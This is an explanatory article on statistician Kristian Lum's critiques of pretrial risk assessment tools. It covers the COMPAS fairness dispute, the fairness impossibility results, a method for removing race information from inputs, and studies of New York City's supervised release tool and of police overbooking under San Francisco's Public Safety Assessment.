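# Kristian Lum's critiques of pretrial risk assessment tools

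## Bail, risk scores and the dispute over COMPAS

A pretrial risk assessment tool scores how likely an arrested person is to miss court or be arrested again if a judge releases them before trial. Many courts in the United States use one. Since 2016, journalists, statisticians and lawyers have argued over whether the scores treat Black and White defendants fairly. The statistician Kristian Lum, one of the critics, argues mainly that a score can pass a fairness test and still reflect bias in the arrest and charge data its developers used to build it.

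After an arrest, a judge can release the defendant outright, order detention, or set cash bail, a sum the defendant must put up to go free before trial. *How Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Unfairness*, an overview from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), says that people who cannot pay face time in an overcrowded jail, strain on family and work, and pressure to plead guilty whether or not they are guilty. Reformers proposed that judges use risk scores to make the decision, so that it would no longer depend on how much money a defendant had.

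*It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes how developers usually build a score. They pick factors that correlated with the outcome in past cases, such as age, criminal record or employment history, give each factor points according to the strength of the correlation, and add the points up. The total corresponds to an estimated probability, which judges often see as a label such as "low" or "high" risk. Supporters expect more consistent decisions and fewer people in jail. Judges usually make the final decision, though Kentucky releases some low-risk defendants automatically. A study by the legal scholar Sandra Mayson, which Bao and colleagues cite, found that a "high risk" label can correspond to a predicted chance of re-arrest anywhere from 10% to 42%, depending on the tool.

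Lum worked on simulation and epidemiology at Virginia Tech and then at a data start-up before joining HRDAG. She was its full-time lead statistician from 2015 to early 2020, according to Amstat News (2020). She moved to the University of Pennsylvania, and later to Twitter and Google DeepMind. The University of Chicago's profile *Kristian Lum* lists her as a founding member of the executive committee of the main academic conference on algorithmic fairness. Her concern with police data goes back to a 2016 study of predictive policing with William Isaac, which compared biased records of drug crime with survey data.

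### Two ways of counting the same errors

The public dispute over COMPAS, a commercial risk score made by Northpointe (now equivant), began in 2016 with ProPublica's investigative story *Machine Bias*. COMPAS rates defendants from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

The reporters set out their method in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Through a public records request they obtained the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They matched the pretrial scores to court records by name and date of birth, and checked whether each person had a new arrest within two years. They counted a medium or a high score as "higher risk" because, according to Northpointe's own guide, supervision agencies take more interest in those scores than in low ones. Their counts for Black and White defendants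 came out like this:

| | No new arrest, low score | No new arrest, higher score | New arrest, low score | New arrest, higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 990 | 805 | 532 | 1,369 |
| White defendants | 1,139 | 349 | 461 | 505 |

ProPublica first calculated the false positive rate, which is the share of people with no new arrest who had received a higher-risk label. It was 45% for Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23% for White defendants (349 of 1,488). Among people who did have a new arrest, 48% of White defendants had received a low score, compared with 28% of Black defendants. Even when only "high" scores were counted, Black defendants were three times as likely as White defendants to receive the label wrongly.

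Northpointe replied that this was the wrong comparison. In equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, the company objects that the reporters' statistics did not account for the two groups' different re-arrest rates. It preferred to measure how often a higher-risk label proved correct. Of the 2,174 Black defendants with that label, 63% had a new arrest, compared with 59% of the 854 White defendants who had it. COMPAS therefore came close to predictive parity, meaning that people with a higher-risk label are re-arrested at the same rate whatever their race. ProPublica had published both percentages itself, so the counts were not in dispute. Both sides counted the same 805 Black defendants who were labelled higher-risk but had no new arrest. ProPublica divided that number by all Black defendants with no new arrest, while Northpointe divided it by all Black defendants with the label.

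An invented example shows how both results can be true at once. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 defendants, and 500 people are re-arrested in the first and 300 in the second. In each group, the tool labels 60% of the re-arrested defendants high-risk, and 60% of its high-risk labels are correct.

In the first group, the tool gives high-risk labels to 300 people who are re-arrested. Those 300 are 60% of the labels, so there are 500 labels in total and 200 are wrong. The group has 500 people with no new arrest, so the false positive rate is 200/500, or 40%. In the second group, the tool labels 180 people who are re-arrested and 300 people in total, so 120 labels are wrong. This group has 700 people with no new arrest, so the rate is 120/700, or 17%. The tool performs equally well in both groups by Northpointe's measure, but people with no new arrest are more than twice as likely to be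 wrongly labeled in the group with more re-arrests.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the general relation:

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-PPV}{PPV}\cdot(1-FNR)$$

Here *p* is the group's re-arrest rate (its base rate), *PPV* is the share of high-risk labels that are correct, *FPR* is the false positive rate, and *FNR* is the share of re-arrests the tool misses. If two groups have the same *PPV* but a different *p*, then *FPR* and *FNR* cannot both be equal across the groups. In ProPublica's data the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants, so some gap in the error rates was unavoidable once the labels were about equally reliable. One can equalize the false positive rates, but lowering the first group's rate in the example to 17% while keeping 60% of its high-risk labels correct would reduce the number of re-arrests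 the tool catches from 300 of 500 to about 129.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that are probabilities rather than labels. They considered three conditions: a score of, say, 30% means a 30% chance of re-arrest in each group; people who are later re-arrested have the same average score in each group; and people who are not re-arrested also have the same average score in each group. All three can hold only if the tool predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates of re-arrest. Relaxing the conditions slightly does not remove the conflict. The theorem covers any way of assigning risk scores, including human judgment.

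So Northpointe could not have closed the gap that ProPublica found without giving up something else, but the gap can still do harm. Chouldechova showed that when a high-risk label brings a harsher penalty, the average penalty among people who do not reoffend differs between the groups by the extra penalty times the difference in false positive rates. If the label meant thirty more days in jail, then at Broward County's rates a Black defendant with no new arrest would spend about six days longer in jail, on average, than a White defendant with no new arrest. Whether that is worse than having labels that are less reliable for one group than the other is a moral question.

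### Taking race out of the inputs

Both parties had counted re-arrests as re-offences. Johndrow and Lum (2017), in *An algorithm for removing sensitive information*, rejected that premise. If police are more likely to arrest Black people than White people for the same conduct, the base rates of 51% and 39% and the error rates based on them partly measure policing, though nobody can say how much. Johndrow and Lum therefore assumed that, unless adequate evidence shows otherwise, the groups reoffend at the same rate. The fairness standard that matches this assumption is demographic parity, under which each racial group receives each risk label at the same rate. Johndrow and Lum asked for a strong version, in which the whole distribution of predicted probabilities is the same for every race.

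A model can still pick up the effect of race through its other inputs, though many people assume that leaving race out prevents this. Johndrow and Lum tested this on ProPublica's Broward County data, using six inputs: age, sex, the number of adult prior offences, and counts of juvenile felony, misdemeanour and other charges. All six were associated with race, prior offences most strongly. They trained a random forest, a model that pools the predictions of many decision trees, on these inputs alone. It still gave Black defendants many more predictions above 50% than it gave anyone else.

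Their remedy is to change the inputs before any model uses them. The basic method replaces a person's value with their rank within their own racial group, then converts that rank back into a value using everybody's data. Suppose a Black defendant with four prior offences is at the 60th percentile among Black defendants, and a White defendant with two is at the 60th percentile among White defendants. If the 60th percentile among all defendants is three, the model uses three for both.

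Adjusting each input separately is not enough, because combinations of inputs can still reveal race. For instance, young people with long records might still be more common in one group after age and record have each been adjusted. In a simulation with 10,000 artificial cases, Johndrow and Lum found that separate adjustments narrowed the gap but left one group with a much longer tail of high predictions. They therefore adjust the inputs in sequence. They first rank age within race, then use a regression model to estimate where each person's prior offences rank given their race and adjusted age. They adjust the juvenile counts and sex next, each time accounting for race and every input already adjusted.

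When defendants tie, as those with no juvenile felonies do, they share a range of percentiles, and the method draws one at random for each of them. To limit the effect of chance on any score, Johndrow and Lum repeat the procedure 50 times and average the results. Any ordinary prediction model can then use the data. They chose to adjust the data, rather than take the simpler route of labelling the top few per cent of each racial group high risk, because one adjusted dataset could go to several developers. The developers' predictions would all meet the standard whatever model they chose.

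The method made predictions nearly identical across races, as intended, with little loss of overall accuracy. Accuracy is usually measured by the AUC, the chance that a tool ranks a randomly chosen person who was re-arrested above one who was not; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC fell from 0.72 to 0.71, and Northpointe had reported 0.70 for COMPAS on the same data.

The results changed more when broken down by race. With a 50% cut-off, the false positive rate fell from 24% to 18% for Black defendants, but rose from 13% to 22% for White defendants and from 12% to 19% for Hispanic defendants. The share of high-risk labels that proved right, Northpointe's preferred measure, rose from 71% to 75% for Black defendants and fell from 67% to 63% for White defendants, widening the gap between them from four percentage points to twelve.

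Anyone who trusts re-arrest data will see that as a new unfairness, since White defendants now receive the label on weaker evidence. Chouldechova found demographic parity hard to justify for predicting reoffending, and Kleinberg and colleagues thought it often neither feasible nor desirable in risk assessment. If the groups do reoffend at different rates, the method hides the difference. Johndrow and Lum answer that no one can tell from re-arrest figures whether they do, and that accuracy measured against a biased record is a poor test. That reply is reasonable, but equality between the groups remains an assumption. Johndrow and Lum say policymakers and ethicists should decide whether the standard is appropriate.

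The method also leaves several problems unsolved. It still predicts re-arrest, so if police patrol one Black neighbourhood more heavily than another, people from the first will still tend to look riskier. Johndrow and Lum assume that re-arrest is an unbiased measure within each race, and acknowledge that this may be false. A court would need to know each defendant's race to compute the score, and the model would use different inputs for two people with identical records but different races. The result depends on how well the chain of regressions fits, so Johndrow and Lum advise against automating the process. Adjusting the inputs also does not control how a judge interprets the words "high risk", and people in the top category may be more likely than not to avoid re-arrest.

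### The data under the scores

In *Layers of Bias*, Eckhouse, Lum and colleagues (2019) sort the objections into three layers. The top layer concerns which statistical tests of fairness a model meets and which it must give up in exchange. The dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe falls entirely within this layer. The middle layer concerns the data. Records from a racially biased justice system distort both the scores and the outcomes used to check them, by an amount nobody can measure. The bottom layer concerns whether it is fair to make decisions about one person based on the behaviour of a group of similar people. Each layer depends on those beneath it, so meeting a fairness test counts for little if the data are unsound.

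This ordering explains why Lum could accept the mathematics of the COMPAS dispute and still think both sides had stopped too early. The bottom layer is harder to use against risk scores in particular, because a judge who relies on experience also generalises from earlier defendants, only without writing the rule down. Lum returned to the problem in *Closer than they appear* (Lum, Dunson and Johndrow, 2021), a statistical treatment of how much individuals differ in risk when a tool can only estimate probabilities from groups.

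Meanwhile the Broward County file had taken on a second life. Computer scientists who invent a method for making algorithms fairer need a benchmark, a standard dataset on which to compare it with earlier methods, and COMPAS became a habitual choice. Bao and colleagues, with Lum as a co-author, argue that it is a bad one. Some of their reasons apply to any pretrial data:

- The outcomes stand in for something else. Re-arrest is not re-offence, and a missed court date is seldom flight; people miss court because of work, transport or scheduling trouble.
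- The inputs depend on somebody's discretion. Officers record race inconsistently, and COMPAS asks whether there is much crime in the defendant's neighbourhood.
- Only people whom a judge released can show whether they would have stayed out of trouble. The data say nothing direct about those who stayed in jail.

Other problems are specific to the COMPAS data. The two-year window extends past the end of many cases, when a new arrest is no longer a pretrial matter and would call for a new assessment. The cut-off between "low" and "higher" risk is arbitrary, and turning a probability into a yes-or-no prediction may itself be misleading. In Kentucky, for example, only 26% of people with the top scores on the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial tool, had a new arrest.

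In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) also identified a mistake in the file. As Bao and colleagues explain, ProPublica applied a two-year cut-off to people without a new arrest but included people with one over a longer period, which inflated the re-arrest rate. The extra re-arrests do not affect the false positive rate, which counts only people without a new arrest, so the 45% and 23% figures still hold. But they raise the share of labels that appear correct, so Northpointe's 63% and 59% are probably too high.

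Bao and colleagues put much of the blame on how computer science publishes. Conference authors sometimes have less than a week to run a new experiment in response to reviews, and they use whatever free data includes people and demographic labels. Reviewers expect comparison with earlier papers, so researchers repeat flawed experiments. One co-author had several times reviewed papers that treated a high-risk prediction as the outcome a defendant would want, because the dataset codes it as "positive". Even a flawless fairness result on this data would not show that defendants fare better, since judges often depart from a tool's recommendations.

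They advise researchers to stop using criminal justice data as a generic test, to use well-designed simulations when a method needs only a demonstration, and to work with criminologists when the aim is to change what courts do. Some of this criticism applies to Lum's own earlier work. She and Johndrow had demonstrated their method on the same Broward County file, although they were writing about risk assessment and explained why they distrusted re-arrest as a measure. The advice also has drawbacks, since access to other court data can take months of applications and a simulation contains only the biases its designer thought to include.

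In an overview from 2025 or later, HRDAG still reports that jurisdictions rarely validate risk assessment tools on their own defendants, so the risk a label implies may not match local outcomes.

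## New York City's supervised release tool

Lum and Shah (2019) use a thought experiment in *Measures of Fairness for New York City's Supervised Release Risk Assessment Tool* to explain how an accuracy test can miss racial bias altogether. Half of a city's Black defendants and half of its White defendants commit a serious crime while awaiting trial, but police arrest all of the Black reoffenders and only half of the White ones. A tool that predicted re-arrest perfectly would flag 50% of the Black defendants and 25% of the White defendants, and every prediction would be correct.

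In a hypothetical example with 1,000 defendants in each group, the tool flags 500 Black defendants and 250 White ones. Another 250 White defendants reoffend, but the records show them as not having done so, and the tool rates them low risk. Comparing the predictions with the records would show no false positives and no missed re-arrests in either group. Yet the tool has missed half of the White defendants who committed a crime and none of the Black defendants who did.

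The analyst cannot find the problem because the records contain the same error as the predictions. More data of the same kind would not help, nor would a different test that still treats re-arrest as the truth. The analyst could notice that the tool flags twice as many Black defendants, but would need outside evidence, such as surveys that ask people about their own offending, to tell whether conduct or policing produced that gap. Statisticians call this problem measurement bias, meaning that the recorded outcome reflects the behaviour of interest differently for different groups. The imaginary tool meets both ProPublica's and Northpointe's standards, so both sides in the COMPAS dispute would have had to pass it.

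In 2014, the Mayor's Office of Criminal Justice asked the city's Criminal Justice Agency (CJA), a nonprofit that interviews arrested people for the courts, to build a tool for a supervised release programme. Defendants in the programme check in regularly with a case manager instead of paying bail. The tool predicted whether a defendant would have a felony arrest before the case ended. It sorted people into five categories, and defendants in the top category, "high", could not join. When the programme opened across the city in 2016, the New York City Mayor's Office described the tool as "validated". CJA had tested it and found an AUC of about 0.67, similar to that of other tools, but its unpublished report contained little about race. CJA gave Lum and Shah the data and code to investigate.

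### Arrests from the stop-and-frisk years

CJA built the tool from records of people arrested between January and June 2009 and followed their cases until June 2011. Those were peak years for stop-and-frisk, the police practice of stopping, questioning and searching people on the street. A federal court later ruled in *Floyd v. City of New York* that the police had applied it in a racially discriminatory way. According to New York Civil Liberties Union figures that Lum and Shah cite, 87% of stops from 2009 to 2011 were of Black and Latino people. If officers search one group far more often than another, they will find more drugs and weapons on that group, even if both groups carry them equally often.

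Lum and Shah could not tell how many of the arrests came from such stops, because the data did not record how an arrest had begun. The data also lacked detailed charges for the re-arrests, so they looked at the charges in the original arrests and assumed that re-arrests followed a similar pattern. About 30% of the felony arrests were for drugs and 9% for possessing weapons. Both charges are common in stop-and-frisk arrests. The state attorney general had found that drug charges made up about 24% of those arrests and weapons charges 12%. Some of the drug and weapons arrests in CJA's data must have had nothing to do with stop-and-frisk, so the combined 39% is not an estimate of its influence.

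Predicting only felonies excluded some of the most doubtful arrests. Marijuana possession accounted for 11% of all arrests in the data but 1% of felony arrests, and trespassing accounted for 6% of all arrests but almost none of the felony arrests.

The remaining arrests included 4.5 felony drug arrests per 1,000 Black residents in Manhattan and 0.3 per 1,000 White residents. In the Bronx, the figures were 2.7 and 1.0. Differences in conduct may explain part of these gaps. The data gave the place of arrest rather than the home address, so Lum and Shah had to assume that most people were arrested near home, which may be a poor assumption in Manhattan. They concluded that the data probably encoded racial bias, but the evidence is circumstantial. They suggested that developers use more recent arrests, or types of arrest that leave officers less discretion. Some criminologists think arrests for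 violence are less biased than others, though this is contested.

### Adding up the points

The tool gave points for eight factors. The table shows the points for two people with an earlier arrest, an open case, no full-time activity and a recent misdemeanour conviction, one aged 16 to 19 and the other aged 40 or over.

| Factor | Points | Aged 16 to 19 | Aged 40 or over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 16–19: 6; 20–29: 1; 30–39: −3; 40 or over: −4 | 6 | −4 |
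| Earlier arrest | Yes: 3; no: −3 | 3 | 3 |
| Open case | Yes: 1; no: −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Full-time work, study, training or caregiving | Yes: −2; no: 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Misdemeanour conviction in the last year | Yes: 2; no: −2 | 2 | 2 |
| Warrant in the last four years | Yes: 1; no: −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Felony conviction in the last nine years | Yes: 1; no: −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Drug conviction in the last nine years | Yes: 2; no: −2 | −2 | −2 |
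| Total | −16 to 18 | 10 | 0 |

*Pursuing Pretrial Justice Through an Alternative to Bail* (Skemer, Redcross and Bloom, 2020), an evaluation of the programme, reports that a score of 5 or more counted as high. The programme would therefore turn the teenager away but could accept the older defendant, whom the tool rated medium. A 25-year-old with the same record would score exactly 5 and also be ineligible.

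After age, having any earlier arrest made the largest difference to a person's score, adding six points even if that arrest never led to a conviction. Policing could therefore affect the tool in two ways, through the record it scored and through the re-arrests it predicted.

Julie Ciccolini, who had worked with Lum on *Layers of Bias*, tested a New York City tool with the same purpose and eight inputs as this one in *Actuarial Injustice* (2018), a master's thesis at Columbia University. Only the prior-arrest factor significantly predicted re-arrest, and a model using only the number of prior arrests did just as well. Ciccolini argued that such tools predict police activity rather than crime. The claim about the other seven factors looks too strong, though, because all eight were statistically significant when Lum and Shah refitted the model to CJA's full dataset.

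### Failing in both directions

Lum and Shah then ran the usual fairness tests, but warned that most of them take felony re-arrest at face value. For tests that required outcome data, they used the 47,370 defendants whom judges had released, about 7% of whom were re-arrested for a felony.

| | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| False positive rate, "high" only | 3% | 7% | 5% |
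| False positive rate, "medium-high" and "high" | 11% | 22% | 17% |

The tool ranked people about equally well in each group. But among defendants with no felony re-arrest, Black defendants were roughly twice as likely as White defendants to have received a high rating. The tool also failed demographic parity, as it gave a high rating to about 11% of Black defendants and about 5% of White defendants among all 92,004 defendants in the data. The programme's exclusion of people charged with violent felonies added to the gap, since 12.7% of Black defendants faced such a charge, compared with 7.3% of White defendants.

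The tool violated predictive parity in the opposite direction. In every category except the lowest, White defendants had fewer felony re-arrests than Black and Hispanic defendants with the same rating. On its face, this is bias against White people, because White defendants were rated high at a lower level of measured risk.

Lum and Shah point out that a gap in re-arrest rates between Black and White defendants with the same rating could also be a correction for over-policing. Suppose that 12% of the people rated high in each group commit a felony, and that police arrest all of the Black offenders but only three-quarters of the White ones. The recorded re-arrest rates will be 12% and 9%. The tool has given the same rating to people who behave alike, but it fails a test that requires equal re-arrest rates. To pass, it would have to rate Black defendants higher than White defendants for the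 same conduct.

Whether New York's tool worked this way depends on how unequal the policing was, which nobody has measured. CJA's report on the tool's methods does not mention a correction, so there is no sign that its designers intended one. Under the incompatibility result, no tool can meet every fairness standard when re-arrest rates differ, but a tool can still fail nearly all of them. COMPAS had at least come close to predictive parity.

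### "Evidence-informed"

Lum and Shah also found problems in how the city turned its data into points. The usual procedure is to fit a model to one part of the data, check it on another part, and then fit the final version to all of it. CJA calculated points from the first part, the second part and the whole, but the tool's set of points matched none of the three. For a drug conviction, for instance, the values were 1, 2 and 3, and the tool used 2. For people aged 40 or over, they were −3, −5 and −5, and the tool used −4. In its report, CJA called the result a "compromise Risk Point system" but did not fully explain the choices.

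The compromise mostly helped young, Black and male defendants, compared with points from the full dataset. That weakens any suspicion that someone adjusted the points against them. The compromise is still a poor way to build a tool, because one person may score higher than another for reasons that neither the data nor a stated policy justifies.

CJA also mishandled the missing outcomes of defendants who stayed in jail. It tried to adjust for them with a Heckman correction, which uses each person's estimated chance of appearing in the data. This method is not valid for logistic regression, the type of model CJA was using, and CJA applied it incorrectly, entering the estimated probabilities directly instead of transforming them as the method requires. As Lum and Shah read the documentation, CJA meant two of these probabilities to add up to a person's overall chance of inclusion, but the sums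 reached as high as 2, and a probability cannot exceed 1. Lum and Shah did not calculate how much the mistake changed anyone's score.

City officials had made many of the important decisions themselves. The Mayor's Office of Criminal Justice chose felony re-arrest as the outcome, picked the model from several that CJA had tested, and set the number of risk categories. It may also have influenced the final points. Such tools are usually called "evidence-based", but Lum and Shah thought this one was at best "evidence-informed".

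### Who lost a place

The fairness results describe what would happen if the city scored everyone, which it never did. Skemer and colleagues found that between May 2017 and January 2019 programme staff screened fewer than 10% of the defendants whose charges made them eligible. Defence lawyers usually decided whom to put forward, and they held back clients they expected a judge to release anyway. Of the 20,073 cases that staff screened, about 17% (some 3,450) failed on the risk score. Judges learned whether a defendant was eligible but generally did not see the score. The score predicted new crime, and New York law largely forbade judges to consider public safety when setting bail.

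Losing a place in the programme did not always make a defendant worse off. Skemer and colleagues estimated that without it, 45% of participants would have had bail set, but 44% would have gone free with no conditions.

Lum and Shah had also asked whether high-risk defendants were unsuitable for supervised release. Nobody had shown that they were, and they might have gained the most from supervision. Skemer and colleagues' evaluation partly answers this by comparing people who scored just below the cut-off with people who scored just above it. Enrolment sharply reduced bail and detention, and the evaluation found no statistically significant rise in new arrests over nine months. This suggests the city could have admitted people just above the cut-off, but it is much weaker evidence about someone with a score of 15.

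### A case for keeping the scores

In 2019 the Center for Court Innovation, one of the three nonprofits that ran supervised release, published its own study of race and risk scores in New York, *Beyond the Algorithm*. Picard, Watkins and colleagues built a nine-factor tool only for research and applied it to about 175,000 people arrested in 2015. Arnold Ventures, the foundation behind the Public Safety Assessment, supported the work.

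They found the racial concerns to be real. Their tool was more accurate than the city's, with an AUC between 0.72 and 0.74 for each group. But among people with no new arrest within two years, it put 23% of Black defendants in the top two of its five risk categories, compared with 17% of Hispanic and 10% of White defendants. Picard and colleagues then calculated what share of each group the city would detain under different rules:

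| Whom the city detains | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| As judges decided in 2015 | 31% | 25% | 22% |
| Everyone in the top two risk categories | 37% | 29% | 18% |
| Only the top risk category | 22% | 16% | 10% |
| Everyone charged with a violent felony or domestic violence | 21% | 19% | 15% |
| People with those charges who are also in the top two categories | 13% | 14% | 13% |

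Relying on the score alone widened the racial gap, even when the rule was strict enough to reduce detention for everyone. The combined rule cut detention by about half and nearly removed the gap. Picard and colleagues concluded that courts should keep risk scores but use them only for defendants facing serious charges. They rejected separate formulas or thresholds for each race as impractical and probably unconstitutional. The same objection would apply to Johndrow and Lum's method, which requires data on each defendant's race.

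The detention figures hold up well against Lum's argument because they only count who would be in jail. The table also shows that using the score reduces detention further, since restricting detention by charge alone would leave 19% of defendants in jail, compared with 13% under the combined rule. It is harder to say whether those 13% are the right people to detain, because the research tool predicted any re-arrest, including for minor offences, where police have more discretion than they do with felonies.

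The published error rates are also inconsistent. Picard and colleagues report a false positive rate for White defendants of 14% under the combined rule, but only 10% when everyone in the top two categories is detained. The combined rule detains only some of those people, so its false positive rate cannot be higher. Their claim that the combined rule also evens out false positives therefore needs checking.

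### After the thresholds changed

In June 2019, before Lum and Shah published, the city raised the cut-off for "high" risk from 5 points to 9. The 25-year-old with a score of 5 could now join the programme. The teenager with a score of 10 was still high-risk, but could enter a new youth track for people aged 16 to 19. The Center for Court Innovation's *Expanding Supervised Release in New York City* (2022) reports that enrolment then grew much faster than its earlier trend, and by similar amounts across racial groups. Detention fell below its trend for non-violent felonies but not for misdemeanours, so some of the new participants were probably people judges would otherwise have released without supervision. The state had passed a bail reform law in April 2019, so the new cut-off may not explain all of these changes.

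That December, as the reform was about to take effect, the city removed every eligibility restriction, so a high score no longer kept anyone out, according to the Center for Court Innovation (2021). An article on the city's website, *Major Bail Reform Is Coming to NY Next Month*, said officials were adjusting the tool to help judges decide how much supervision people needed. Gotham Gazette reported in 2020 that the nonprofits running the programme still used a risk tool. Scores can also matter when they are used to set supervision levels. Under the original rules, a higher category could mean more frequent check-ins, and a defendant who missed one risked having bail set.

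The score that New York judges see today comes from a different tool, the Release Assessment from the New York City Criminal Justice Agency (CJA). It predicts whether a person will return to court, and judges receive it for nearly everyone whom police hold for a first hearing. CJA introduced the current version in November 2019 to replace one from 2003, and its *Guide to Pretrial Release Assessment* (2026) shows that this version is still in use. Lum was one of seven outside experts who advised on the redesign. Luminosity and the University of Chicago's Crime Lab New York (2020), in *Updating the New York City Criminal Justice Agency Release Assessment*, note that taking part was not an endorsement.

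The new outcome, a missed court date, does not depend on where police patrol, so it avoids part of the problem in the thought experiment. Several inputs, including convictions, pending cases and warrants, still reflect past contact with the police and courts. Recommendations for Black and White defendants have become much more equal. The 2003 version recommended release without conditions for 41% of White and 32% of Black defendants, according to ideas42's *Redesigning NYC's Pretrial Release Assessment* (2021). In the new version's first months, the figure was 84% for both groups. Much of this change comes from leniency, since the racial gap can only be small when most people receive the same recommendation.

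Judges often disregard the tool's recommendations. Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* covers 251,917 hearings from 2021 to 2023. The tool recommended release without conditions in 79% of violent felony cases, and judges granted it in 25%. For non-violent felonies, the figures were 77% and 42%. Among people the tool recommended for release in its first months, ideas42 reports that judges released 72% of White defendants and 69% of Black defendants, and that Black defendants were the most likely to have bail set.

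## Police charges and the Public Safety Assessment in San Francisco

In New York, Lum and Shah had questioned the outcome that a tool predicts. In *The impact of overbooking on a pre-trial risk assessment tool*, Lum, Boudin and Price (2020) tested an input, the charges that police list when they bring an arrested person to jail. They asked how often a charge that never led to a conviction had made the advice to the judge stricter under the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool that more than 40 jurisdictions had adopted. Megan Price was HRDAG's executive director, and Chesa Boudin was a public defender in San Francisco, where the Public Defender's Office supplied the assessments.

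In San Francisco, the officer who brings someone to the county jail tells the deputy which charges to book the person on. According to Lum and colleagues, almost nobody checks this choice. Overbooking means booking an arrested person on more serious charges than the facts warrant. For example, an officer who finds one illegal gun could book its owner for three guns or, in an extreme case that one of the three authors had encountered as a public defender, for murder. An earlier study of the public defender's clients, by Emily Owens and others in 2017, found that people of colour received more serious booking charges, and that this was one of the largest sources of racial disparity in the city's criminal justice system.

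Prosecutors are supposed to discard inflated charges, but they take about 48 hours to decide what to file. One purpose of the PSA is to get low-risk people out of jail quickly, so staff complete it within 24 hours. If they waited for the prosecutor, everyone would spend days in jail, including the people the tool would have helped to release, so they have to use the police's version of the charges.

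### Four steps to a recommendation

A nonprofit, the San Francisco Pretrial Diversion Project (SF Pretrial), completes the assessments. In 2016 and 2017 the procedure had four steps:

1. Staff calculate two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. These depend on age, pending cases, past convictions, past jail or prison sentences and missed court dates. Staff also work out a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent arrest, which takes the current charge into account.
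2. Staff check the booking charges against a list that includes murder, robbery, carjacking and felony domestic violence. Any charge on the list produces "Release Not Recommended", the strictest result, and ends the assessment. So does extradition, or a violent charge combined with the violence flag.
3. For everyone else, staff look up the two scores in a grid. It gives one of four levels: release with court reminders, release with two phone check-ins a week, release with four check-ins a week (at least two of them in person), or "Release Not Recommended".
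4. Staff raise the result by one level if the booking includes a charge from a second list, such as arson or misdemeanour domestic violence. They do the same if the violence flag is on but the current charge is not violent.

Suppose someone scores 2 for risk of missing court and 3 for risk of a new arrest. The grid recommends release with court reminders, the lightest level. But if police book that person for robbery, the assessment ends at step 2 with "Release Not Recommended", which is three levels stricter. Two days later the prosecutor drops the robbery charge, and the person eventually pleads guilty to petty theft. If petty theft had been the only charge at booking, the assessment would have recommended release with reminders.

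### Running the tool twice

The Public Defender's Office had saved its clients' PSA forms as scanned images. Lum and colleagues obtained 2,450 of them, entered the contents into a spreadsheet by hand, and matched them to court records showing how each charge had ended. After removing duplicates, incomplete forms and forms they could not match, they had 1,916 records. (The removals they list would leave 1,936, a small discrepancy that the paper does not explain.)

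They then wrote code that applied the PSA's rules and compared its results with the forms. The final recommendation matched in 97.4% of cases. Most mismatches came from one cell of the grid, where staff had to check for felony charges and seem to have interpreted the rule in different ways. Outside that cell, 99.5% matched.

For each case, the code calculated one recommendation from the booking charges and another from only the charges that ended in conviction. Both calculations used the same scores for missing court and new arrest. The comparison covered the 88.3% of records in which the courts had settled every charge, or about 1,690 cases.

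Unproven charges made the recommendation stricter in 27.4% of the cases. Using the conviction charges instead of the booking charges reduced automatic exclusions under step 2 from 29.4% to 8.7% of cases, one-level increases from 23.7% to 9.1%, and violence flags from 20.2% to 9.3%.

### Equal effects from unequal charges

The next table shows how often unproven charges triggered each part of the tool.

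| Effect of unproven charges | Black defendants | Non-Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic exclusion | 24.5% | 18.1% |
| One-level increase | 16.9% | 17.0% |
| Violence flag | 14.5% | 8.2% |
| Stricter final recommendation | 27.2% | 27.5% |

Lum and colleagues used only two racial groups because the court records were inconsistent about the others. Among people with several records who were listed as Hispanic at least once, an average of 36% of their records listed them as White.

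Black defendants received more unwarranted exclusions, but their final recommendations did not become stricter more often, because more of them were already at or near the top of the scale. Suppose police book two people for robbery and a prosecutor later drops both robbery charges. The grid would have given the first person court reminders and the second "Release Not Recommended". Both receive an unwarranted exclusion, but it changes only the first person's recommendation. Someone one level below the top can also get the same recommendation with or without the exclusion, if the court convicts them of a lesser charge that still raises the result by one level.

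The equal final figures are therefore poor evidence that overbooking affects the groups equally, and they also depend on San Francisco's grid. If officials made the grid more lenient, fewer people would start with the strictest recommendation, and unproven charges could move more people back up to it. Because Black defendants had more unwarranted exclusions, a reform intended to release more people could create a racial gap in the effect of overbooking. Judges also see the exclusion and the violence flag on the form, so these may influence them even when the final recommendation is unchanged.

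### Testing the 27%

A conviction is an imperfect measure of what someone did. A guilty person may be acquitted, and some defendants plead guilty in another case as part of a deal covering both, which the main analysis counts as no conviction in the first case. When Lum and colleagues removed those joint deals, the figures fell but the pattern remained. Different standards of proof also explain some of the gap. Police need only probable cause to arrest someone, while a conviction at trial requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, so some charges would fail even if every officer booked people fairly. The 27.4% therefore measures the effect of unproven charges, not all of which were necessarily inflated.

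Other errors could instead cause the analysis to undercount inflated charges. Plea bargaining often starts from the booking charges, so an inflated charge can lead to a more serious conviction. Several studies, including one by Lum and others on bail in New York City, have found that detention itself leads people to plead guilty. An inflated charge could therefore produce a strict recommendation, then detention, then a guilty plea, and the analysis would count the charge as justified.

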